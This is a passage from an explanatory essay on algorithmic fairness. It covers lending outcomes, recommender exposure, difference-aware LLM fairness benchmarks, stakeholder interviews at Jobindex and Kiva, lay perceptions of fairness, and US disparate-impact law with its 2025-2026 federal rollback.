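Liu and colleagues call this the outcome curve. They prove that if people with higher scores gain more from a loan, the curve rises to a single peak or plateau and then falls. They also prove that a bank that only maximises profit cannot lower the group's average score if, as here, it is stricter than the borrowers' own interests require.

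Suppose the bank also serves a second group of 1,000 people, of whom 90% have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 90% of this group and 20% of the small, disadvantaged one. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group. Turning away good customers in the large group would cost the bank more than making bad loans in the small one, so it lends to 90% of both, and the small group's average score falls by 5 points. Under equal opportunity, the score falls by about 6 points in this example.

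The result depends heavily on group size. If the groups were equally large, demographic parity would lead the bank to lend to 40% of each. The disadvantaged group would then gain 8 points, the most possible, but half of the other group would lose loans they would otherwise have received.

With different numbers, the order of the criteria can reverse. Liu and colleagues prove that when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one group's is shifted lower, demographic parity can harm the disadvantaged group while equal opportunity helps it. In other cases, equal opportunity makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness rule. They conclude that no general rule can determine which criterion gives better outcomes. Simulations with the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used agreed with the theory.

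They also suggest choosing the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score most while limiting how much profit the bank loses. In the example with 1,000 people in the larger group, lending to 40% of the disadvantaged group would cost the bank 0.6% of its profit, whereas demographic parity would cost it 11% and leave the group worse off.

This alternative depends on an accurate forecast of how a loan affects people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that learns this effect from past data on what followed an existing classifier's predictions, instead of assuming the effect is known. But a lender may have little such data on the people it would newly approve, because it previously rejected similar applicants.

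The model of Liu and colleagues covers only one round of lending and counts a refusal as harmless, although someone who can't borrow may lose a home or a business. It uses credit scores to measure how well people are doing, but they are an incomplete measure. It also assumes that the bank knows everyone's true chance of repaying. If the bank instead underestimates the disadvantaged group, fairness criteria help in more situations, because some of the extra loans go to people who were already good borrowers. The same bank can therefore have reason to choose one policy if it doubts its records and another if it worries about later harm.

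Recommendations also have later effects. Liu and colleagues mention that computer advertisements in the 1980s targeted men and arguably contributed to the present gender gap in computing. An advertiser that shows a course only to the people already most interested in it may predict their interest accurately each time and still leave a group further behind.

### Songs and news

Drawing on Hervé Moulin's work on the economics of distribution, Ekstrand and colleagues list four reasons for giving someone a share of something: the person may have a right to it, need compensation for a disadvantage, deserve a reward for their contribution, or be best able to use it. They think the last reason, which they call fitness, is the most natural one for recommender systems, since a system is meant to show each user the most useful items. But how much the other reasons matter depends on the setting, as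 music and news illustrate.

If a music service pays artists for each play, exposure affects their income. Suppose two singers have relevance 0.80 and 0.77, and the service always lists them in that order. Under the usual logarithmic model of attention, the first place gets 59% more attention than the second, so a 4% difference in relevance could become a 59% difference in income. The second singer's complaint is about reward, so it supports giving exposure in proportion to relevance. The service can add up exposure over thousands of lists, as Biega and colleagues propose, because a singer who is paid the same for every play has no financial reason to care which listener it came from. If the relevance scores mostly reflect earlier popularity, new artists also have a claim to compensation, which proportional exposure would not provide.

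In news recommendation, readers may lose the most. Suppose a town is evenly divided over a new tram line, and a news app shows supporters only articles in favour and opponents only articles against. Both sides get equal exposure in total, and every reader may be happy with the list. The app would pass tests of provider-side fairness and equal recommendation quality, yet nobody would see the opposing case. As with image searches for "CEO", one reader's skewed list cannot make up for another's, so the app has to check the range of views in each list, or at least in what each reader sees over a week.

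Guaranteeing every view a minimum share is difficult because someone has to decide what counts as a view. A minimum share for every position would promote even the claim that the tram causes cancer. Music and news also differ only in degree, since newspapers earn money from exposure too, and music also shapes what people know of other cultures. This contrast is inferred from general principles, not from evidence of what musicians and readers actually lose.

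An AI system that answers questions directly can leave its sources with no exposure. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, compare two requests to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. If someone asks for coffee shops in San Francisco, the shops benefit from being named, and the usual provider-side criteria apply. If someone asks how to roast coffee beans, the model can give an answer drawn from many websites without sending the reader to any of them. The websites would then have equal exposure because none would get any. Their owners' complaint would be against the company that runs the model, and comparing the websites with each other can't reveal that problem.

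### When groups should be treated differently

Most of the criteria so far treat a difference between groups as a warning sign, but sometimes a system makes a mistake by ignoring such a difference. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Google's Gemini model recommended Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, to play the last emperor of China. The paper also cites 2024 research by Obermeyer and others as evidence that medical models that ignore race can be worse at correcting racial disparities than models that use it.

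Wang and colleagues found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models rewarded treating groups identically. They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Some questions test facts, such as that US law allows a synagogue to prefer Jewish candidates when hiring a director to plan its policies. Others depend on values, such as which person should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota person or a white American.

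They measure difference awareness as the share of the first half that a model gets right. Contextual awareness is the number of those right answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model distinguishes between groups when it should not. A model needs to do well on both, since a model that always favoured the disadvantaged group would do well on the first and badly on the second.

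Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Prompts telling three of the larger models to avoid bias reduced their difference awareness in nearly every case. This may be partly because the models were following instructions, since one prompt stated that using any protected characteristic was illegal.

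Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the four value-based tests with newer models. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier, so they had each model decide whether group membership mattered before answering. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's reported overall accuracy.

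| Subject of the questions | Right when groups differ: asked directly | Right when groups differ: two steps | Right when groups are alike: asked directly | Right when groups are alike: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 42% | 97% | 96% |
| Offensive statements | 27% | 44% | 92% | 94% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 90% | 44% | 14% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 56% | 96% | 65% |

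The two steps helped with the first two subjects, with almost no downside. On affirmative action, however, the model almost stopped identifying occupations in which neither group needed extra help. Even when asked directly, it had been wrong in over half of those cases, so it had no initial tendency toward equal treatment.

The explanation Zhang and colleagues propose also fits some subjects better than others. On offensive statements, the model got 44% of the questions right when they gave it the correct answer to the first step and 43% when they gave it the wrong one, so its errors there probably did not come from failing to ask whether the group mattered. On cultural appropriation, the difference between giving it the correct and the wrong answer was 48 points. Prompts to reconsider also had mixed effects. Two of the three versions cut GPT-5.6-Luna's difference awareness to below 9% on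 every subject, but all three greatly improved another new model, GLM-5.1, on offensive statements.

Scores on the value-based questions measure agreement with the people who wrote the questions. Someone who opposes affirmative action would disagree with many of the answers counted as correct. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the tests that match their own values instead of averaging all eight.

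The disagreement also arises outside language models. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues point out in *Fair Enough?* that one way to stop a neutral rule from harming a group is to give that group more favourable terms, which is itself a double standard based on group membership. They describe how Amazon once offered same-day delivery all around Roxbury, a mostly black neighbourhood of Boston, but not in Roxbury itself. Amazon said that demographics had played no role. In that case, the company could have extended delivery to Roxbury without considering anyone's race. A bank that wants equal lending rates across groups usually has no such easy remedy, and may have to use different thresholds for different groups.

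### Models with no fixed use

The discussion so far assumes that someone knows what the system is for, but a general-purpose language model might both screen job applications and edit love letters. Anthis and colleagues argue that such a model cannot be fair in general by any of the usual technical criteria.

One reason is that group criteria apply to a particular population. The classifier in the hiring example fails demographic parity because the groups' base rates differ. In a city where 45% of each group is qualified, the same classifier would select 47% of both groups and satisfy demographic parity. A language model has users in both kinds of place and many others, so it has no single pair of selection rates to compare.

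The information a model should use also depends on the setting. A lender may want it to ignore gender, but a doctor needs it to take pregnancy into account. Removing personal information everywhere would damage ordinary text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If a developer removed Portugal from the text, the reader could no longer work out that Alice probably went to Brazil. Leaving personal details out of a request doesn't help much either, because models can often infer a writer's age, location and gender from the text. A system that combines two models may also be unfair even if each model is fair on its own.

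The word "impossibility" in Anthis and colleagues' title is stronger than their argument. They acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically, and that new criteria designed for general-purpose models might avoid the problem. Under their reasoning, the older criteria also still apply to specific uses. An employer that uses a language model to screen applicants for one job has a population, a decision and eventually an outcome, so it can check the model as it would any other classifier. But a developer cannot run that check once and conclude that the model is fair for everyone else.

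### Which features favour which criteria

The features can conflict. For example, a bank may distrust its records but also fear that extra loans will end in default. The table therefore gives reasons for and against each criterion, but someone still has to judge which feature matters most.

| Feature of the setting | What it favours | Where the inference is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A positive decision punishes | Equal false positive rates | Rests on intuition, and gives no acceptable size for a gap |
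| A positive decision helps | Equal true positive rates | The help may be unwelcome or scarce |
| The records are accurate | Individual fairness, equalized odds, or exposure in proportion to relevance | The records alone cannot show that they are accurate |
| The groups are alike and the records are distorted | Demographic parity or equal exposure | Misfires if the groups really differ, as in the hospital |
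| A better measure of the outcome exists | Replacing the recorded outcome before comparing groups | The new measure may have biases of its own |
| The decision changes people's later prospects | The best expected result for the disadvantaged group, within a limit on cost | Needs a reliable forecast, and a refusal may do harm too |
| Exposure is income | Exposure in proportion to relevance, added up over many lists | Relevance may reflect past popularity |
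| Each list informs its reader | A range of views in each list | Someone has to decide which views count |
| A difference between groups is relevant | Different treatment, with checks on cases where it is not justified | People disagree about which differences are relevant |
| The system has no fixed use | A separate test for each important use | Nobody can test every use |

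## Do the people affected agree on what is fair?

Someone has to judge which features of a setting matter most, and the people affected have an obvious claim to a say. Some researchers have interviewed people involved with a particular recommender system, while others have asked members of the public to judge decisions that satisfy different fairness criteria.

### A Danish recruitment agency

For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 people connected to Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal and employs Kaya. They were 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job-seekers and representatives of five companies. For each vacancy, a recommender ranks CVs from a database of over 160,000, and a recruiter decides whom to contact.

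When Kaya and Bogers asked what fairness meant, people in every group tended to start with job qualifications. In their view, anyone who can do the job should have the same chance, whatever their age, gender or origin. The groups also had concerns of their own. Several job-seekers wanted companies to explain rejections. Two sales managers wanted small firms to reach the same candidates as famous ones. One recruiter thought it unfair to waste candidates' time on jobs they would not get. That is hard to combine with a wish found in all the groups, to show each job to as many people as possible. A company manager described fairness as choosing what is best for the team, but other company representatives regretted having hired people because they resembled their colleagues.

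The interviewees then discussed how to check a list of 20 recommended candidates, and Kaya and Bogers matched their ideas to existing measures.

| What interviewees wanted | Who raised it | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| A list that mirrors the pool of qualified candidates | All groups | Conditional demographic parity |
| Attention to who is near the top | Mainly recruiters | Skew, which compares a group's share of the top places with a desired share |
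| A varied list | Job-seekers and companies | Diversity across categories such as age and gender |
| More job-seekers reached overall | One employee | Coverage, the share of job-seekers who ever appear |
| Equal service for small firms | Mainly sales staff | Gap in the average number of candidates contacted for each type of company |

Proportional representation and equal quotas can conflict. One interviewee imagined 25 qualified candidates, five of them women, and thought that one in five of those contacted should be a woman. A list of 20 would then include four women. An equal quota would require ten, twice as many as the pool contains. Only one of the 40 interviewees fully supported equal quotas, although a company's HR partner thought some fields might need them.

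Kaya and Bogers report that people moved from individual fairness towards group fairness once they had to evaluate a list. This change is smaller than it sounds, because if each of the 25 candidates has the same 80% chance of making the list, the expected number of women is also four. The interviews may also have caused part of the change, since the researchers had already read out a group-based definition of fairness and described a list with only men at the top. Some interviewees found that list stereotyped, while others assumed the men were better qualified.

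Despite the broad agreement on qualifications, people disagree about what counts as one. Two sales employees wanted to include personality or cultural fit. Staff reported that some customers refused recent graduates, people near retirement or women with small children. Kaya and Bogers add that women may have had less chance to gain the experience a job requires, so comparing only qualified people can preserve that disadvantage.

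Seven of the nine job-seekers were men, and few companies agreed to take part. Kaya and Bogers have not yet applied the measures to real recommendations. In their recruitment survey, 74 of 246 job-seekers said they had experienced unfair treatment, and they most often suspected age was the cause, so an audit that checks only gender could miss the problem they suspected most.

### Lenders and borrowers

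Employees of the loan website Kiva feel obligations to its lenders, although Burke saw no issue of fairness among the lenders. In *The Many Faces of Fairness*, Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 employees from nine teams and found four ideas of fairness. One judges loans by their consequences, favouring those that do the most good or carry the least risk. Another is equal opportunity for borrowers. A third leaves lenders to decide who deserves a loan, and the last concerns Kiva's duties to everyone involved.

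Even Kiva employees who want equal opportunity could disagree about whose loans to show first. Women have historically had less access to finance, which is a reason to put their loans first. But women on Kiva are much more likely than men to get funding, so equal opportunity within the site would mean putting men's loans first.

Employees also said that the loans that help people most are often risky. One saw no conflict between impact and risk, because a lender who gets $25 back can lend it again. Arithmetic partly supports this view. If a lender always relends the money and 96.4% of loans are repaid, as on Kiva overall, $25 funds about $694 of loans on average before it is lost, compared with $250 at a repayment rate of 90%. The riskier loans would therefore have to do almost three times as much good per dollar lent to do more good overall. Some may, so Kiva still has to weigh impact against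 risk.

In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such views into indicators that Kiva could monitor. They held three workshops with nine employees, who discussed who gets funded, how the site portrays borrowers, and who should control the order of loans. One participant suggested rotating loans like stalls at a farmers' market, so that each gets a turn in the best place. Another worried about "playing God" if Kiva told lenders which loans were fair or important.

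Each workshop chose three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion (how many lenders come back to lend regularly) and the funding rate of loans that are about to expire or nearly funded. But the participants struggled to combine their indicators into an overall assessment, partly because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others.

The first of these indicators is a doubtful measure of fairness. More regular lenders mean more money for borrowers overall, but Kiva might retain those lenders by favouring loans with appealing photographs. One workshop participant said it was unfair to steer lenders towards a large, clear picture of a smiling face. An increase in lending could therefore hide worse treatment of some borrowers.

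Both studies relied on employees to speak for everyone else. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues could not get lenders' details for privacy reasons, and language and distance made it hard to include borrowers. The results show how Kiva's staff understand their obligations, but borrowers might have quite different complaints.

### Creators and dating-app users

In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) asked people on the provider side to design fairness measures. Six content creators and seven dating-app users took part in four focus groups. The creators mostly complained of getting too little exposure, while the dating-app users mostly complained of being exposed to the wrong people. Two participants who had asked not to see men still received likes from them, and another received a racist message.

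One creator designed a measure that rates a platform as fair if demographic groups' average exposure is within 5% of each other. A dating-app user's measure counts how often the app shows people profiles they would reject outright. The usual exposure formulas would count each of those views as a benefit to the person whose profile was shown.

Participants in the same group sometimes wanted incompatible things. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, but another participant, who made such art, thought a ban would be unfair. Dating-app users wanted more varied recommendations to reduce discrimination, but feared that the variety would also expose transgender people to abuse.

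Participants also saw problems with their own measures. One pointed out that an app could meet a fairness target by driving away most of the group it was supposed to help. The same participant said that more transparency would make an app feel fairer "even if it isn't", so a platform might improve its fairness ratings without treating anyone better. Nine of the 13 participants were women and 12 described themselves as white, so the sample leaves out many people's experience of these platforms.

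### Residents who never open the app

A travel app can fill a town with visitors and help push up its house prices. Residents who never use the app leave no clicks or ratings in its data, so an audit of users and providers will miss them.

*Multistakeholder Fairness in Tourism* (Müllner, Schreuer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 papers to compare how two fields approach fairness. Tourism management researchers typically involve local people in deciding what would be fair, and consider differences in power between them and businesses or governments. Computer scientists usually start with a measure, such as equal exposure for attractions.

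Müllner and colleagues suggest choosing measures based on local people's aims. For example, an app could try to reduce overcrowding by recommending popular places less often. But this could improve the measure without reducing overcrowding. If the app sends 1,000 visitors a day to a village of 200 people instead of a large city, it spreads visits more evenly but may make the villagers' lives much worse. Its designers would need to ask both the villagers and the people in the city. Their review is only indirect evidence of what residents want, since it covers published research and includes no new interviews.

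### What does the general public prefer?

Experiments can reach more people than interviews, but they often recruit people with no connection to the system. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found that demographic parity best matched lay people's choices in both scenarios they tested. Their method adapted the questions to each participant, so it needed only a few to find the closest match. The result held when they told participants about the more complicated criteria and made those easier to apply.

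By contrast, people interviewed at Jobindex wanted equal rates only among qualified candidates. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, a 2018 study, asked people in the US to judge ways of dividing money between two loan applicants. If one has a 90% chance of repaying and the other 60%, a lender could split the money equally, give it all to the first applicant, or divide it 60 to 40, in proportion to their chances. Participants tended to prefer the proportional split. This is compatible with the finding of Srivastava and colleagues, because a preference about two individuals does not settle how to compare groups. The experiment also tested reactions to outcomes, not to the definitions behind them, and people can like the same outcome for different reasons.

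The format of a question can influence which kind of fairness people consider. According to *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), people have to work out percentages to judge fairness between groups, which even many college-educated people cannot do in their heads, and the way a chart presents the figures can affect their judgement. The paper therefore asks about pairs of individuals. This is easier, but it draws attention to individual fairness, much as a list of 20 candidates draws attention to groups.

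Small examples can also make it hard to tell what people consider fair. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), 75 people rated the fairness of a tool used in organ transplants, and the researchers inferred which of three criteria they favoured. Each rating covered ten donor-recipient pairs. If each group has five pairs, one pair counts for a fifth of its group's average, so participants may be reacting to one odd case instead of a pattern.

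Wording also affects people's judgments of fairness. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) cites evidence that lay people find demographic parity easier to understand than other criteria and closer to their own views. In the paper's own experiment, some participants learned about the 80% rule and that the model had failed it. People who know that US law treats failing this rule as evidence of harm may call the model unfair partly out of respect for the law.

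People's politics and race also affect what they consider fair. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) studied attitudes to algorithms for hiring and bail. People of all political views liked algorithms that ignored group membership and disliked those that favoured privileged groups, but they disagreed about algorithms that favoured marginalised groups. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated these about as highly as the neutral ones, while conservatives and members of the racial majority rated them about as badly as the discriminatory ones. They disagreed partly because they had different beliefs about who is marginalised.

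The effect of the stakes is harder to isolate, because studies of different decisions usually differ in other ways too. In the focus groups, creators and dating-app users wanted opposite changes in exposure, possibly because creators who lose viewers may lose income, whereas dating-app users who reach the wrong viewers may be in danger. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) gives such differences as a reason to build a criterion for each setting from people's answers to paired comparisons. The resulting criterion still depends on whom the researchers ask and how they word the comparisons.

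### Does disagreement mean that no criterion is right?

Disagreement about fairness does not prove that every criterion is wrong, or that all are equally good. Doctors once disagreed about whether washing their hands saved patients, and one side was right. Either conclusion about fairness would also require that people still disagree when they know the relevant facts and set aside their own interests. The interviews cannot establish this, because most of the creators and dating-app users were unsure how the algorithms worked, and nearly everyone interviewed had something to gain or lose.

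Some of the disagreements may also be smaller than they look. Creators want more exposure and many dating-app users want less, but both could agree that a platform should show people to the audience they want to reach. At Kiva, lenders' claim to repayment and borrowers' claim to an equal chance can both be valid, even though they conflict because money is limited. The public's split over marginalised groups is partly about facts, such as who has less access to jobs.

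Other disputes would probably continue even if people had more information. The illustrator and the maker of AI art could agree on how the software works and still disagree about what artists are owed. Such cases are a reason to be cautious about arguments that rely on intuition, including Hedden's example of the coins. An intuition that many thoughtful people do not share provides weaker support for a criterion, though the intuition may still be correct.

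Agreement doesn't prove that a criterion is fair, either. If most people prefer demographic parity because it is the easiest criterion to understand, their preference is weak evidence that it is the fairest. Almost everyone at Jobindex could be wrong to trust qualifications that reflect earlier discrimination.

People may not need to agree on an ideal to make progress. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), a dissertation based on five studies with over 100 participants, argues that nobody can fully achieve fairness but practitioners can still make incremental improvements. This approach works best for clear wrongs. People who disagree about quotas can still agree that a dating app should not expose its users to racist abuse. The approach gives less guidance when every available change makes someone worse off, as when Kiva promotes one borrower above another.

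### Should stakeholders decide?

People affected by a system often know things its designers do not, such as the harm unwanted exposure can do. They also have to live with the result, which gives them a claim to influence it even when experts know more. But neither reason is enough to make their preferences final. For example, some of Jobindex's customers, who are also stakeholders, did not want to hire mothers of small children.

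Power affects whose preferences count. A Kiva employee said there were limits to how far the site could push lenders, who can take their money elsewhere. Borrowers usually have fewer alternatives. Giving more weight to lenders' wishes for this reason may be sensible, since borrowers need the money, but it does not show that the lenders' idea of fairness is better. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues warn that participation can increase inequality by giving more influence to people who are most vocal or have the most free time.

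The choice of participants can have the same effect. In the Jobindex study, 26 of the 40 interviewees worked for the agency. In a vote, they would have outvoted the job-seekers and companies combined, though this is not a problem if the aim is to collect ideas. Small samples can also miss ideas. If one job-seeker in ten holds a view, a random sample of nine job-seekers has a 39% chance of including nobody who holds it.

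Even a large and representative vote might not produce a winner. Suppose Kiva gives equal votes to borrowers, lenders and its local partners, and asks them to rank three ways of ordering loans.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Underfunded first | Popular first | Safest first |
| Lenders | Popular first | Safest first | Underfunded first |
| Partners | Safest first | Underfunded first | Popular first |

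Two groups out of three prefer "underfunded first" to "popular first", two prefer "popular first" to "safest first", and two prefer "safest first" to "underfunded first". Whichever order Kiva chooses, a majority would prefer another. Smith and colleagues suggest using social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences, to balance ideas of fairness in a recommender. The theory offers many voting rules that can give different results, so someone has to choose one.

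People may change their minds about what is fair once they see what a criterion does, so a single round of interviews records only their first reactions. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) argues that participation should continue while a system is built and used, and that interviews alone rarely produce a measure ready to apply. Participants would then need to see how the system treats everyone, but most research on explanations concerns why one user received one item. A job-seeker at Jobindex could learn why the system suggested their CV for a vacancy and still not know how often it passes over people of their age.

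## What do laws and technical standards require?

A legislature can decide a question about fairness while the people affected still disagree. Laws against discrimination generally apply whether a manager or a classifier makes the decision. They forbid some ways of choosing people and require a justification for others, but they seldom specify a fairness criterion.

### Two kinds of discrimination in US law

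Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against discrimination at work, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. Cases under Title VII follow two theories. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face.

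The Supreme Court accepted the second theory in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company had not shown that they predicted how well people did the work. The court called such requirements "built-in headwinds", as Burrows (2026) recalls in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991.

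Which legal theory applies to a discriminatory algorithm depends on where the discrimination comes from. Edwin Eboigbe distinguishes three sources in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026). A discriminatory rule deliberately written into the code is a case of disparate treatment, and a discriminatory pattern learned from skewed data is a case of disparate impact. When the cause is an untested design choice, such as which outcome to predict, Eboigbe sees a third, less developed theory, under which companies have a duty to investigate.

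### The four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of disparate impact.

The classifier in the hiring example has a ratio of 0.68, so it fails the rule even though it satisfies equalized odds. A perfect classifier would do worse, with a ratio of 0.5, because group B has half as many qualified applicants. The employer could pass by making more mistakes. If it still selected 80% of qualified applicants in each group but raised the false positive rate from 20% to 38% in both, the ratio would reach 0.8.

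The rule is crude in other ways too. An employer that selects 95% of one group and 76% of another passes, although it rejects the second group almost five times as often. With only ten applicants in each group, an employer that selects six from one and four from the other fails, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The guidelines therefore let the agencies consider statistical significance and small numbers.

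The rule never had the force of a statute. According to the EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, the agency can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

### When an employer can justify the gap

An employer that fails the four-fifths rule may still be within the law if it can show that its selection method is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The law firm Parsons Behle gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is legal only if the business needs it. A haulage company might be able to justify this requirement for people who load lorries, but not for its office staff.

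Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, describes a case in which an employer lacked the defence. A trucking company had rejected women for driving jobs because of a test, with no evidence that the test was related to the work. Many of the women had already done the same work successfully. The EEOC obtained a settlement for the women in 2021.

Business necessity shifts attention from selection rates to how well the method identifies people who can do the job. The employer in the hiring example could point out that its classifier selects qualified applicants four times as often as unqualified ones. But a justified method can still be unlawful if the employer refuses an alternative that would serve it equally well and harm the group less. A rejected applicant could identify such an alternative.

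| | Current classifier | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 56, of whom 48 are qualified | 50, of whom 44 are qualified |
| Selected from B | 38, of whom 24 are qualified | 44, of whom 28 are qualified |
| Qualified among all selected | 72 of 94 | 72 of 94 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| True positive rate in A and B | 80% and 80% | 73% and 93% |

The alternative finds the employer just as many qualified people and passes the four-fifths rule, so a court might well prefer it to the original classifier. But it violates equalized odds, which the original met, because a qualified applicant from A now has a worse chance of being selected than one from B.

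### Why separate thresholds are risky

The simplest technical fix would be to lower the threshold for group B until the employer selects 45 people from B instead of 38, which brings the ratio just above 0.8. But the employer would then reject some people from A who scored as well as the seven extra people from B, and those rejected could sue for disparate treatment.

Congress banned this repair for many employment tests in the same 1991 law that confirmed disparate-impact liability. The law forbids employers to adjust test scores, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban ended the US Employment Service's practice of grading ethnic groups separately. A lawyer might argue that a classifier's score isn't a "test" in this sense, but an employer would take a considerable risk by relying on that argument.

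Throwing out test results can also be unlawful. In 2003, the city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, then discarded the results because almost everyone who qualified was white. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The court left employers more freedom to consider different groups while designing a test. It is unclear how that applies to a classifier, because developers often retrain a model after seeing its results, which leaves no clear end to the design stage.

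Legal limits affect much of the research on fair classification. When Hardt and colleagues calculated what equal opportunity would cost a lender, they gave each racial group its own threshold. A US lender that did this would risk a disparate treatment claim under credit law. An organisation may therefore be able to lawfully measure a fairness criterion but not use the standard method of meeting it.

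### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. The order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using disparate-impact theory in their civil rights work.

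In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. On 9 June the office replied that they were not. It argued that disparate-impact liability tends to "incent — and even coerce" employers to make decisions based on race, as quoted in CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*.

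The hiring example shows how that could happen. An employer worried about its ratio of 0.68 has a motive to take seven more people from group B because of their group. Burrows replies that the law forbids only *unjustified* disparate impact, so an employer with a job-related test doesn't need to do this. Burrows is right about what the law requires, but proving that a test is job-related costs money, and an employer might find it cheaper to adjust its numbers. Neither side's argument establishes how many employers do so.

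The opinion still allows some disparate-impact claims but makes them much harder to win. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer need only show that its method is reasonable, useful or helpful for a valid business purpose, and it can generally use aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal-background checks. The hiring classifier would probably pass under either this standard or the older one. The choice of standard matters more for weak tools. For example, a classifier that selected 52% of qualified applicants and 48% of unqualified ones might count as "useful" but would hardly count as necessary.

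People who sue must also show that a specific practice directly caused the gap and identify an equally effective alternative that produces a smaller gap. Title VII already lets a court treat a decision process as a single practice if nobody can separate its parts, so a whole classifier might qualify. Identifying an alternative is harder. The one in the table above would meet the requirement, but a rejected applicant seldom has the data to build one like it.

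The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling (National Law Review, *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact*, 2026). It also does not amend Title VII or abolish claims by private individuals or under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

Agencies acted on it quickly. On 29 June the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, so employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on them in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases that summer, arguing that they exceed its authority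 and effectively require companies to consider race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

Federal agencies are moving to drop the four-fifths rule. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations effective 31 July, though it still requires selection methods to be job-related. The EEOC planned to publish its own rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Employers must still keep the records that the 1978 guidelines require, because the White House extended that requirement in June, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026), so they may be collecting data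 for a test that the EEOC no longer wants to apply.

On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to end another source of data, the yearly reports in which large companies give the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) quotes Lucas as saying that if such data motivates a decision even "in part", the employer is "into unlawful territory". Taken literally, that might cover an employer that chooses a classifier because it narrows a gap. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said that discrimination would become harder to prove. The effect on tests of classifiers may be limited, because the reports count workers but not rejected applicants, so nobody could calculate selection rates from them. But investigators often used them to decide which companies to examine.

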